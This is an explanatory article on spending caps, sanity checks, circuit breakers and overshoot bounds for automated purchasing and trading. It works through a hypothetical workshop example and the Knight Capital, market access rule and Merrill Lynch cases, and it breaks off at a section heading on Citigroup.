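# Hard limits, sanity checks and circuit breakers on automated pricing and spending

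## What a limit on automated spending is, and how much loss it leaves possible

Many firms, including stockbrokers, online shops and advertisers, let software set prices, place orders and pay bills with nobody approving each step. More recently, people have begun handing purchases to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. Such software repeats a mistake as fast as it does its ordinary work. For example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The usual protection is a fixed rule outside the program that compares a simple quantity, such as a price, a total or a count of orders, with a limit somebody chose in advance. When the quantity passes that limit, the rule blocks the action, requires confirmation or stops everything for a while.

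Limits on automated spending are deliberately crude. They apply whether or not a purchase is a good idea, so they still work when the program's purchasing decisions are wrong. They cap the loss, but the maximum possible loss depends on details that a figure like "$1,000 a day" leaves out.

### Five limits on one purchasing program

A hypothetical bicycle workshop runs a program that tracks its stock and orders parts from suppliers. On an ordinary day, the program makes about eight purchases and spends about $600.

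Before a payment takes effect, a sanity check tests whether a single price, size or payment is plausible. For example, a supplier's price list might show a brake cable at $400 instead of the $4 the workshop normally pays, because somebody left out the decimal point. A check that blocks any price more than twice the median of the last ten prices for the same part would catch this error. Stock exchanges do something similar with a price band, the range around a reference price within which they allow trades.

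The price test does not check quantity. If a faulty stock count leads the program to order 10,000 cables at the correct price of $4 each, the bill is $40,000. So the workshop adds a cap of $250 on each purchase.

Then a supplier's confirmation messages stop arriving. The program treats its $200 order for tyres as lost and resends it every four seconds. Each order has a normal price and is under $250, but together they cost $50 a second, or $180,000 an hour. Catching this requires an aggregate cap, which is a limit on the total over many actions. The workshop sets one at $1,000 a day.

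A daily cap does not stop a slow fault. One that wastes $900 a day stays under the cap and costs $27,000 over 30 days. A fast fault can use up the whole day's allowance in the first half-minute of the morning, leaving nothing for real orders. A velocity limit, which restricts the number or value of actions within a set period, helps with the fast fault. If the workshop allows three purchases in any ten minutes, the tyre loop spends $600 and then has to wait. At that rate it can still spend $3,600 an hour until it reaches the daily cap.

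The last addition is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts a whole activity for a time when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The workshop's version stops all purchasing for two hours once the other limits have blocked five orders in an hour. It stops good orders as well as bad ones because five blocked orders probably mean the program itself is faulty. Stock markets have long had breakers that close all trading when a share index falls far enough. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, by the economist Lucy Ackert for the Government Office for Science, reviews them. How well a breaker protects against losses depends on which quantity it measures. On 6 May 2010, more than 300 US securities traded at prices down 60% or more within moments, but the market-wide breaker did not trigger because it followed the Dow Jones index. The US had no breaker for single shares at the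 time.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Any of these limits can be hard or soft. A hard limit automatically blocks the action, and neither the system nor its operator can bypass it. A soft limit warns or asks for confirmation but lets the action go ahead.

Banks also use the words "hard" and "soft" for these controls. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined Citigroup's London broker, describes a hard block as one that an individual trader cannot override. In May 2022 a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped part of it, but the trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once, from a window that listed 711 messages and showed only 18 without scrolling.

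Some of the better figures on how often people override warnings come from hospitals, where infusion pumps have hard and soft maximum doses. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in one intensive care unit for newborns. The hard maximum stopped 160 attempts, some at many times the permitted dose. Staff overrode 79% of the soft alerts, but a nurse may have a good reason to continue, so this is not a failure rate. Staff also reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after a soft alert. Soft limits therefore prevent a good deal of harm, but a calculation of the worst possible loss has to leave them out because people can override them.

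A hard limit stops only what passes through the system that enforces it. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* notes that a clinician who meets a hard limit must either reprogram the pump or stop using its dose-checking software, and the second option bypasses the limit. Usually, someone can also change the limit itself. Under Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a customer with the right permissions can lift a monthly cap by hand, after which it will not trigger again that month unless the customer raises the amount. It is reasonable for a human owner to have that power. But if the workshop's program holds the password to the account where the workshop sets the cap, the cap is not a hard limit, because the program can lift it.

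### Before the action or after it

All five of the workshop's limits act before an order goes out. In securities trading these are called pre-trade controls, as distinct from post-trade controls, which check only orders already executed. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that many trading firms ran pre-trade controls on their own servers, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm's systems. Later checks cannot prevent the first loss, but they catch problems that no single order reveals, such as an invoice for more than the quoted price.

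Checking a charge against the limit in advance is harder when the cost is not yet known. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the amount of text processed, and the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested a way round this. Before each call, the program reserves a cautious estimate of the cost, and it refuses the call if the remaining budget would not cover that estimate. After the call, it returns any unused money to the budget. The default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so the program can refuse calls that the budget would have covered. With a fivefold reserve and $240 left, for example, it refuses a call that would have cost $50.

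A cap can also fail when several copies of a program share one budget. Suppose the workshop has spent $900 of its $1,000 and five copies each try to spend $100. If all five read the balance before any of them updates it, each finds $100 left and buys, bringing the total to $1,400. When Khan ran this kind of race with parallel agents, they overshot the budget in all 30 runs. With a lock that let only one agent at a time read and update the counter, they overshot it in 0 of 30.

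### When the check itself cannot run

The workshop's price test needs the last ten prices. If the database that holds them is down, the program can either buy anyway (the check fails open) or not buy (it fails closed).

An important check in Citigroup's systems failed open. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the same incident, the soft limit on the order's total value had no market data, so it displayed a message saying so and let the trader continue. Missing data had also made unreliable the figure that the trader used to confirm the order's size, so two safeguards failed together. Failing open is a general concern because the conditions that break a check are often the ones in which errors get through elsewhere.

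A check that fails closed can cause an outage when it breaks. On 12 June 2025, a policy record with blank fields caused a worldwide crash of the program that checks Google Cloud customers' quotas, according to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025). Customers' requests failed because the check could not run. Google's report, which the company Ventrata reproduced on its status page, includes a plan to redesign the check so that it fails open.

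Either choice can be right. The workshop loses very little by going a few hours without brake cables, so its price test should fail closed. A cloud provider whose customers run shops and hospitals probably loses less by allowing some unmetered use than by cutting them off. A compromise is often possible. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends having substitute data ready, so that a price check with no current quote can use the last sale or the previous day's close.

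### How far spending runs past a cap

Few aggregate caps stop spending as soon as the total reaches them. The seller has to report the charge, a ledger has to add it to the total, a stop signal has to go out, and orders already under way have to finish. The loss this delay allows is easy to bound.

Call the cap C, the fastest rate at which the program can spend r, and the delay between reaching the cap and the end of spending d. When the total reaches the cap, the program has spent C. During the delay it can add at most r × d. After that it adds nothing. So:

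total spent ≤ C + r × d

The second term is the overshoot, the amount spent beyond a cap before the cap takes effect. For the tyre loop, with a $1,000 cap, $50 a second and a ten-second delay, the bound is $1,000 + $50 × 10 = $1,500. (Purchases come in lumps, so the one that crosses the line can add up to its own size on top.)

The overshoot doesn't depend on C, so lowering the cap to $500 saves $500 but leaves the overshoot unchanged. To stay under an absolute ceiling, the workshop has to set its cap at the ceiling minus r × d. Google Cloud advises customers to set a budget slightly below their absolute limit, since they pay for any overage, and r × d is the margin they need. If r × d is larger than the ceiling, no cap will work. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced spending caps for developers who use Google's Gemini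 models, with a delay of about ten minutes and the overage at the user's expense. A loop that spends $50 a second would spend $30,000 in ten minutes, so no cap could keep it under $1,000.

The remaining ways to reduce the overshoot are to shorten the delay or slow the spending. Smaller limits can slow it. A limit of $250 per purchase and three purchases in any ten minutes allows at most $750 of spending in that time. Enforcing both limits before each purchase cuts the ten-minute overshoot from $30,000 to $750.

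An alert that a person reads also works as a cap, but with a very long delay, because somebody has to open the message, work out what is happening and find the off switch. At Citigroup, the trading system raised 284 alerts about oversized orders within seconds. The team on duty did not escalate them, and the trader who had made the mistake cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. Old data can add hours to the delay. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before it sends any notice.

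| What stops the spending | Delay | Overshoot at $50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Check before every purchase, with one locked counter | None | $0 |
| Automatic cap on the workshop's program | 10 seconds | $500 |
| Automatic cap on Gemini use | About 10 minutes | About $30,000 |
| Person who acts on an alert within the hour | 1 hour | $180,000 |
| AWS budget alert, before anybody reads it | 8 to 12 hours | $1.44 million to $2.16 million |

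The bound also assumes that spending stops after the delay. Google Cloud's caps pause new requests, but storage and other standing resources keep incurring charges. A program that can sign a lease may leave its operator owing far more than the program has paid.

### The two errors of a threshold

Any threshold will block some legitimate purchases (false declines) and let some bad ones through. Suppose the workshop blocks any price above five times the usual one. This catches a missing decimal point, but not a supplier who quietly triples a price. A threshold of one and a half times the usual price would catch that supplier, but it would also block honest rush orders during a shortage. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better information, such as what other suppliers are charging today.

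The right limit depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose wrongly blocking an order costs $20 of somebody's time, and letting a bad order through costs $400. If q is the chance that an order is bad, blocking it is worthwhile when q × 400 exceeds (1 − q) × 20, or when q is above about 4.8%. The workshop should therefore block some orders even though they are very probably fine. If a bad order would cost $4,000, the break-even chance falls to about 0.5%, which is a reason to check large purchases more strictly than small ones. Card issuers apply the same logic to fraud scores.

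q is based on experience, which can go out of date. If a metal shortage triples the price of every cable in a week, the price test blocks all of them just when the workshop is running out. Somebody will then reasonably loosen the test, and may forget to tighten it again. In March 2020, as markets swung at the start of the pandemic, Citigroup staff changed a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the setting until after the May 2022 accident. The FCA found that the old 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders in that accident. FINRA asks brokers to document temporary changes to credit and capital limits and make sure that they are reversed.

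A threshold that updates itself doesn't rely on anyone remembering to change it, but it can miss a gradual price rise. The workshop's test compares each new price with the median of the last ten, so a supplier who raises a price by 5% every week never comes near the limit of double the median. After a year, the $4 cable costs about $50. Adding a fixed ceiling of $20 would stop the rise in the 33rd week, provided that somebody keeps the ceiling up to date.

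## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Much of its business came from retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade, which passed it small investors' orders. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of Knight's programs spent 45 minutes making trades that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case against Knight. The firm accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

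### An old program with a broken counter

The program that failed was an order router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system sent it customers' orders, known as parent orders. SMARS split each parent order into smaller child orders and sent them to whichever exchanges had shares to trade. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders of 100 shares each. The router has to count the shares it has bought so that it stops at 1,000.

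SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which originally used a counter to detect when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in SMARS for use in another application, which left Power Peg unable to detect completed orders. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and since nobody was using it, the fault stayed hidden for seven years.

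The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Each order for the scheme needed a flag, a yes-or-no setting that told SMARS to use the new code. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe as long as the new code replaced Power Peg on every server, because a "yes" would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

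SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

### Ninety-seven e-mails

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., while SMARS was processing customer orders for the early trading session. An internal system began sending a group of Knight staff e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". They had received 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30.

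Nobody acted on the e-mails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. They referred to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, with no mention of a server having the wrong code or of money being at risk. But the missed server had caused them and they arrived in real time, so anyone who followed one up would have had a fair chance of finding the fault before Knight lost any money. Staff also didn't use them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

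### What happened after the opening

Seven servers handled the new scheme's orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders with the reused flag, started Power Peg and began sending child orders. It kept sending more as the exchanges filled them. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but it could not pass this on to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, the 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades), or about 19,000 per order. The executions covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. For comparison, Knight's US market-making business averaged about 2.5 million trades a day, according to its third-quarter results (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

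By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74 (a short position) and would have to buy them back.

Knight lost money partly because its own trading moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. The program pushed up the prices of many shares as it bought them, and Knight then had to sell them for less (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*).

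The program also lost money on trades that left no position behind. Martens (2012) quotes an analysis of that morning's trades by Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex, who found that the program repeatedly bought at the sellers' asking price and almost immediately sold at the buyers' lower bid. In the energy company Exelon, each round trip lost about 15 cents a share, and the program could make 40 round trips a second. At 100 shares a trade, roughly Knight's average that morning, this comes to $36,000 a minute in one stock. Hunsader thought almost all the trades he charted followed this pattern, though this can't have been true of the trading as a whole, since Knight ended up holding billions of dollars in positions. Buying and reselling the same share adds nothing to a position, so a position limit does not limit these losses.

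### The controls that Knight had

Knight had some controls on erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed customers' orders in-house. All three came before SMARS, and the customers' orders were sensible when they passed through. The error began in SMARS, the last step before the market, where Knight had very few controls.

One of the few controls inside SMARS was a price cap. When SMARS received a parent order, the cap limited a buy order's price to no more than 9.5% above the best offer at that time, and a sell order's price to no more than 9.5% below the best bid. The same limit carried over to the child orders. However, the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

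Extending the cap to them would have helped only a little. The cap was a sanity check on price, and most of Knight's trades were at plausible prices. According to the SEC, the price moved by more than 10% in 37 of the 154 stocks in which Knight dominated trading. In most of the others, the cap would have blocked nothing, however many times SMARS repeated the order.

Knight also had a limit on quantity that was very strict on paper. When its systems could not match an execution to the unfilled part of any parent order, they placed the shares in a holding account called the 33 Account. Power Peg's surplus trades went there, so its balance was a fairly direct measure of the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which is its long and short positions added together rather than netted. But it had not connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's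 overall exposure. The limit was therefore not a hard one, and no warning appeared when the account passed it.

To notice the problem, staff depended on a screen called PMON, which showed the positions resulting from executed trades. Around the opening, senior staff saw on it that a large volume of positions was building up in the 33 Account. PMON raised no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so a viewer had to know that the limit for this account was $2 million. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports became inaccurate just as the positions were growing fastest. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, which made it hard for staff to work out where the new ones had come from.

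One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight had also set position limits for some groups, although these excluded outstanding orders and so understated exposure. It had no equivalent for SMARS or for the firm as a whole.

The SEC noted that SMARS also lacked a control to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Knight's systems already held the information needed for this comparison, which would have suited the fault better than any dollar limit. Most thresholds that are tightened to catch more errors also block more legitimate orders. But a router has no good reason to buy 2,000 shares for a customer who asked for 1,000, so this check could be strict without blocking much legitimate business. It would have stopped Power Peg soon after the first parent order was filled.

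### How the repair made things worse

In *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), the head of the NYSE's parent company said that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. Traders at other firms told the reporters that a trading firm normally has a simple command that stops everything, and were baffled that Knight had let the program run for more than half an hour.

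Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly.

Rolling back the seven servers spread the fault to them, because the new code was the reason they were working. Without it, they treated the flag as an instruction to start Power Peg, as the eighth server had done all along. New parent orders reaching them then set off the same endless buying and selling. Returning to the previous version was a natural response, since the trouble had begun on the day the new software went live. The SEC did not say when the rollback happened, so it isn't possible to say how much of the loss it caused.

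Disconnecting SMARS would have required no diagnosis. The SEC criticized Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, an engineer takes a considerable personal risk by disconnecting a router that carries at least 1% of US share trading, while continuing to look for the bug is a normal part of the job.

### What a connected limit would have saved

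Suppose Knight had linked the $2 million limit to order entry, so that SMARS stopped when the 33 Account reached it. The long and short positions came to about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. If they grew at a constant rate:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.46 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

At the average rate, the limit would have taken effect in about one second. In the bound C + r × d, C was the $2 million cap and d was the 45-minute delay, so nearly all of the $6.65 billion was overshoot.

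The rate actually varied. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading volume on the NYSE that morning with the average of the previous seven days. By their figures, it was 12% higher in the first minute, 116% higher by the third, and six times greater at its peak at 9:58. If Knight's positions grew in proportion to the extra volume, they grew about a fiftieth as fast in the first minute as at the peak. The peak rate can't have been lower than the average, so the first-minute rate was at least $49,000 a second, and the account would have reached $2 million within about 41 seconds. This estimate is rough, but it puts the halt within the first minute even with the slow start.

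After a halt, Knight would still have had to sell or buy back $2 million of shares, plus anything that exchanges filled from orders already on their way. Knight actually lost $460 million on a gross position of $6.65 billion, or about 6.9%. At the same rate, it would have lost about $140,000 on $2 million. The loss would probably have been smaller, because a small position is easier to sell and prices had not yet moved far.

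A $2 million limit might not have been workable for Knight. The 33 Account held several kinds of position, and a firm that traded billions of dollars of shares a day might have reached $2 million without any malfunction. Knight might well have chosen a higher limit if reaching it actually stopped the router. The table shows what a higher limit would have cost, using the average rate and the same 6.9%.

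| Gross limit linked to order entry | Time to reach it | Loss on closing the position |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None (the actual event) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a limit 500 times looser than the one Knight had written down would have prevented about 85% of the loss. False alarms would have cost far less. Popper gives Knight's revenue for the second quarter of 2012 as $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day. At that rate, the loss equaled the revenue Knight would have given up by closing the entire firm for 100 trading days, not counting the effect of customers leaving.

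### What the exchanges stopped and what they cancelled

The exchanges had their own safeguards, including single-stock circuit breakers adopted after the crash of May 2010. The circuit breakers halted trading in at least six NYSE stocks that morning, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings*. China Cord Blood had risen by more than 150%, Kronos Worldwide by 19% and Trinity Industries by 17%, while Molycorp had fallen by almost 18% and CoreLogic by more than 11%.

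Six is a small number beside the 154 stocks that Knight's program was trading, but the breakers had not malfunctioned. The NYSE said that its systems and breakers operated normally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). The breakers measured price moves in each stock, and most of these stocks did not move far enough to trip them. An exchange's breaker protects traders from extreme prices. It isn't built to detect one broker buying a hundred times what it needs at prices that look ordinary. In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that the new breakers had helped to limit the event's impact. That is fair for the market as a whole, but they did little to protect Knight.

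Exchanges can also cancel trades after the fact. The NYSE reviewed irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six of them, where prices were 30% or more away from the day's opening price. It let all of Knight's other trades stand. Daily Maverick names five of the six stocks: Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, E-House, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. *Glitch causes big swings in some stocks* (Gogoi, 2012) reports that Wizzard had closed at $3.50 the night before and passed $14 in the first minutes of trading.

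About ten years before its 2012 loss, Knight mistakenly sold a million of its own shares, and officials agreed to void the trades, according to *Knight's $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012). After the 2010 crash, regulators narrowed the grounds for cancelling trades so that traders would know in advance which ones would stand. Knight asked the SEC for an exemption in 2012 but did not get one. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, respected the decision but said that this was an error "by any definition" and that Knight would have liked more flexibility (Lincoln Daily News, 2012).

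Joyce had a point, since nobody disputed that the trades were a mistake. But cancelling 4 million executions would have passed Knight's problem on to the people on the other side, who may already have resold the shares or bought others because of the trades. Schapiro told an industry meeting that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses", as Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported. The refusal to cancel also gave brokers a strong incentive to install their own limits, because they could no longer count on an exchange to undo a disaster.

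### The rescue and the penalty

On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of all the positions at a loss of about $440 million. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Knight later put its trading losses at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. It had held about $468 million in cash at the end of 2011.

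Knight's share price fell 32% on the Wednesday and another 63% on the Thursday. On Monday 6 August, a group of investors that included Jefferies, Blackstone, TD Ameritrade and the trading firm GETCO invested $400 million in return for preferred shares. They could convert these into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, well below the market price. This gave them about 70% of the company, according to Euromoney's *Hotspot’s August FX volumes plunge on Knight’s near death experience*. Knight survived, and on 1 July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO to form KCG Holdings.

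The SEC issued its order against Knight in October 2013, in the first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software procedures, its order routers and the link between firm-wide capital limits and order entry. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short sales. A broker must mark these orders as short and, before selling, have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow the shares. Knight had done neither for the short sales that Power Peg generated.

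### Why earlier reviews missed the gap

Before the market access rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and concluded that they met the requirements. But the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which can't reveal a missing control. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON was unable to stop an order. When the SEC (2013) announced the penalty, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component failed and what would then limit the harm.

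Knight's written description of its controls was also incomplete. It left out whole trading desks, and staff were still adding important systems to it in March 2012, when the chief executive signed the annual certification. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, which the SEC accepted was a drafting error. The error probably made no difference to the events of August, since the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all believed that Knight was in compliance.

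Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, after it ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend using test data. On Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight limited the quoting system to market hours, set it to stop quoting after it received an execution, and added a check of the test data to the firm's disaster recovery checklist. These changes were sensible, and the second was an automatic stop, but they dealt with only one system and one cause. The SEC found that Knight had not considered more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. SMARS still had no automatic stop ten months later.

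## The US market access rule and firms whose limits were too loose

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 because some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to the exchanges without any check. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight broke it. It requires brokers to have limits but lets them choose the size. Merrill Lynch, and later Citigroup in London under similar British rules, had hard limits and still sent mistaken orders that pushed down share prices.

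### Orders that nobody checked

A broker that belongs to an exchange attaches an identifying code to the orders it sends there. Some brokers let customers use this code. Under an arrangement called naked access, the customer's orders reached the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Schapiro (2010), in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting*, cited an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in US shares. The customers were often high-frequency traders, who gained a fraction of a second by bypassing the broker's systems.

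The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code, including trades it had no means of stopping. According to the SEC (2010), some brokers may have been relying on a customer's assurance that it had suitable controls. Schapiro gave an example of the danger from September 2008, when a burst of mistaken orders from one firm drove a share's price down by more than 90%. The exchange had to cancel many trades and adjust the closing price.

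The SEC banned naked access and also applied the rule to everything else a broker sends to an exchange, including trades for the broker's own account. This broader scope proved important because the errors at Knight and Merrill Lynch began inside the firms.

### What a broker has to do

The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to set two aggregate caps in advance, a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. The broker's systems must reject any order that would take the total past the relevant cap.

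The total counted against a customer's threshold has to include orders that the broker has sent but the exchange has not yet filled. Suppose a customer with a $10 million threshold has bought $6 million of shares and has another $3 million of buy orders waiting. A new $2 million order would bring the exposure to $11 million, so the broker has to reject it. If the system counted only completed trades, it would calculate $8 million and let the order through. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups had this weakness.

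Brokers must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, whether the problem lies in one order or in several over a short period. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a law firm's account of the rule, gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would miss the mistake, but a sanity check that compares the price with the current quote would catch it.

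The rule also covers duplicate orders, which are harder to define. A router like Knight's may send ten identical child orders by design, so someone has to decide how much repetition a duplicate check should allow.

All these financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can use software from an exchange or another supplier that is independent of the customer, but only the broker may decide to change a limit during the day. The broker can hand some legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but never the credit and capital thresholds. In her SEC statement on adopting the rule, Schapiro described the danger of letting a customer "police itself".

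The checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to execute the order, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A broker can rely on manual checks only for an order handled entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket.

Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

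### What "reasonably designed" leaves to the firm

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to limit the broker's exposure, with "appropriate" thresholds, but it contains no dollar amounts, share counts or percentages. A broker for small investors and a broker for high-frequency traders can therefore choose quite different limits.

In their answers, the SEC staff say a firm should be able to show why it chose the amount of each credit or capital threshold, how that amount meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the amount is still right. A firm that has picked a very large round number will struggle to show how it meaningfully limits exposure.

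Firms' freedom to set their own limits is hard to avoid, since any single figure would be too tight for a large bank and too loose to be useful for a small one. But this freedom gives a trading desk a good reason to set its limits high, because an overly tight limit immediately costs the firm money by delaying real orders and annoying customers, while a loose one costs nothing until someone makes a mistake.

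### Cost and delay

The SEC expected brokers to spend about $100 million setting up the new systems and another $100 million a year running them, according to the law firm Shepherd Smith and Edwards. Knight alone lost more than four times the yearly figure in 45 minutes, even though the rule was in force. The spending therefore protects against such losses only if firms choose limits that work.

The SEC received 47 comment letters on the proposal, by WilmerHale's count, and adopted the rule largely as proposed, with a few concessions. One lets brokers use a risk model to discount unfilled orders, since many are never filled. With a 50% discount, the $3 million of unfilled orders in the example above would count as $1.5 million, so the new order would bring the total to $9.5 million and go through. The discount avoids a false decline, but if all the orders fill, the exposure is $11 million.

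In June 2011, the SEC also postponed the 14 July compliance deadline for the credit and capital thresholds, and for the whole rule as it applied to bonds, so that brokers could develop and test the controls (Federal Register, 2011). The July deadline still applied to the price, size and duplicate checks on shares.

The SEC made very few concessions on speed. Checking each order before it is sent takes time, which naked access existed mainly to save. But the rule has no exemption for fast traders, and the staff said in its answers that it applies even to the constantly changing quotes of market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell. Since every broker has to run the checks, a fast trader loses an advantage over slower rivals but does not fall behind other fast traders.

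### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch passed its orders through four hard limits: a maximum number of shares, a maximum value, a price check and a duplicate check. Senior managers in the business units chose many of the thresholds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. For most orders from the desk that served large institutions, they set the maximum value at $250 million and the maximum number of shares at between 5 million and 25 million.

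The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, for which Merrill's limit was 5 million shares per order. That limit allowed a single order as large as about 63 days of the stock's total trading. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some of its limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

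The SEC found that Merrill's orders had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In September 2012, a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, instead of spreading it over the day as the customer had asked. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99% in about the same time. Both orders were far below the 5-million-share limit.

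The worst example of a size limit set too loosely involved shares in Anadarko Petroleum. Less than a minute before trading closed on 17 May 2013, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares at whatever price was available. The trader then worried that part of the order was stuck and entered another for 150,000, with instructions to sell aggressively. According to Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, the price had dropped from $90.24 to one cent by the time both orders were complete. The exchanges cancelled every trade at or below $87.56. The company's market value briefly fell by $45 billion, according to Germaine (2016), *Merrill Lynch Pays $15.5M In 'Mini-Flash' Crash Fines*.

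The 400,000 shares were worth about $36 million and equaled 12% of Anadarko's average daily volume, which implies an average of about 3.3 million shares a day. The table compares two of Merrill's limits with each stock's daily volume.

| Share | Average daily volume | Limit of 5 million shares | Limit of 50,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SEC's thinly traded example | 79,000 | 63 days' trading | 63% of a day's trading |
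| Anadarko | About 3.3 million | 1.5 days' trading | 1.5% of a day's trading |

No single number of shares suits both stocks. A limit of 50,000 shares is still generous for the first stock but would block many ordinary institutional orders in Anadarko. A limit set as a percentage of daily volume fits both much better, but it would have to be below 12% to stop the larger Anadarko order. That order caused trouble because Merrill sold so much within a minute, and it might have done little harm if spread over a whole day.

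A check that compared the current price with the price at the start of the order would have suited this error better. If the limit had been a 5% fall, Merrill's system would have stopped selling at about $85.73.

Merrill reviewed its controls and confirmed that the limits were in place and working as expected, but it did not consider whether such high thresholds were effective. Knight's review had a similar gap. Merrill asked exchanges to cancel clearly erroneous trades more than 200 times between July 2011 and October 2014. It could have checked how many of the orders behind those trades its limits would have blocked.

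Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, and paid six exchanges another $3 million. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The exchanges also found that two of its desks had not set any capital threshold by the deadline.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

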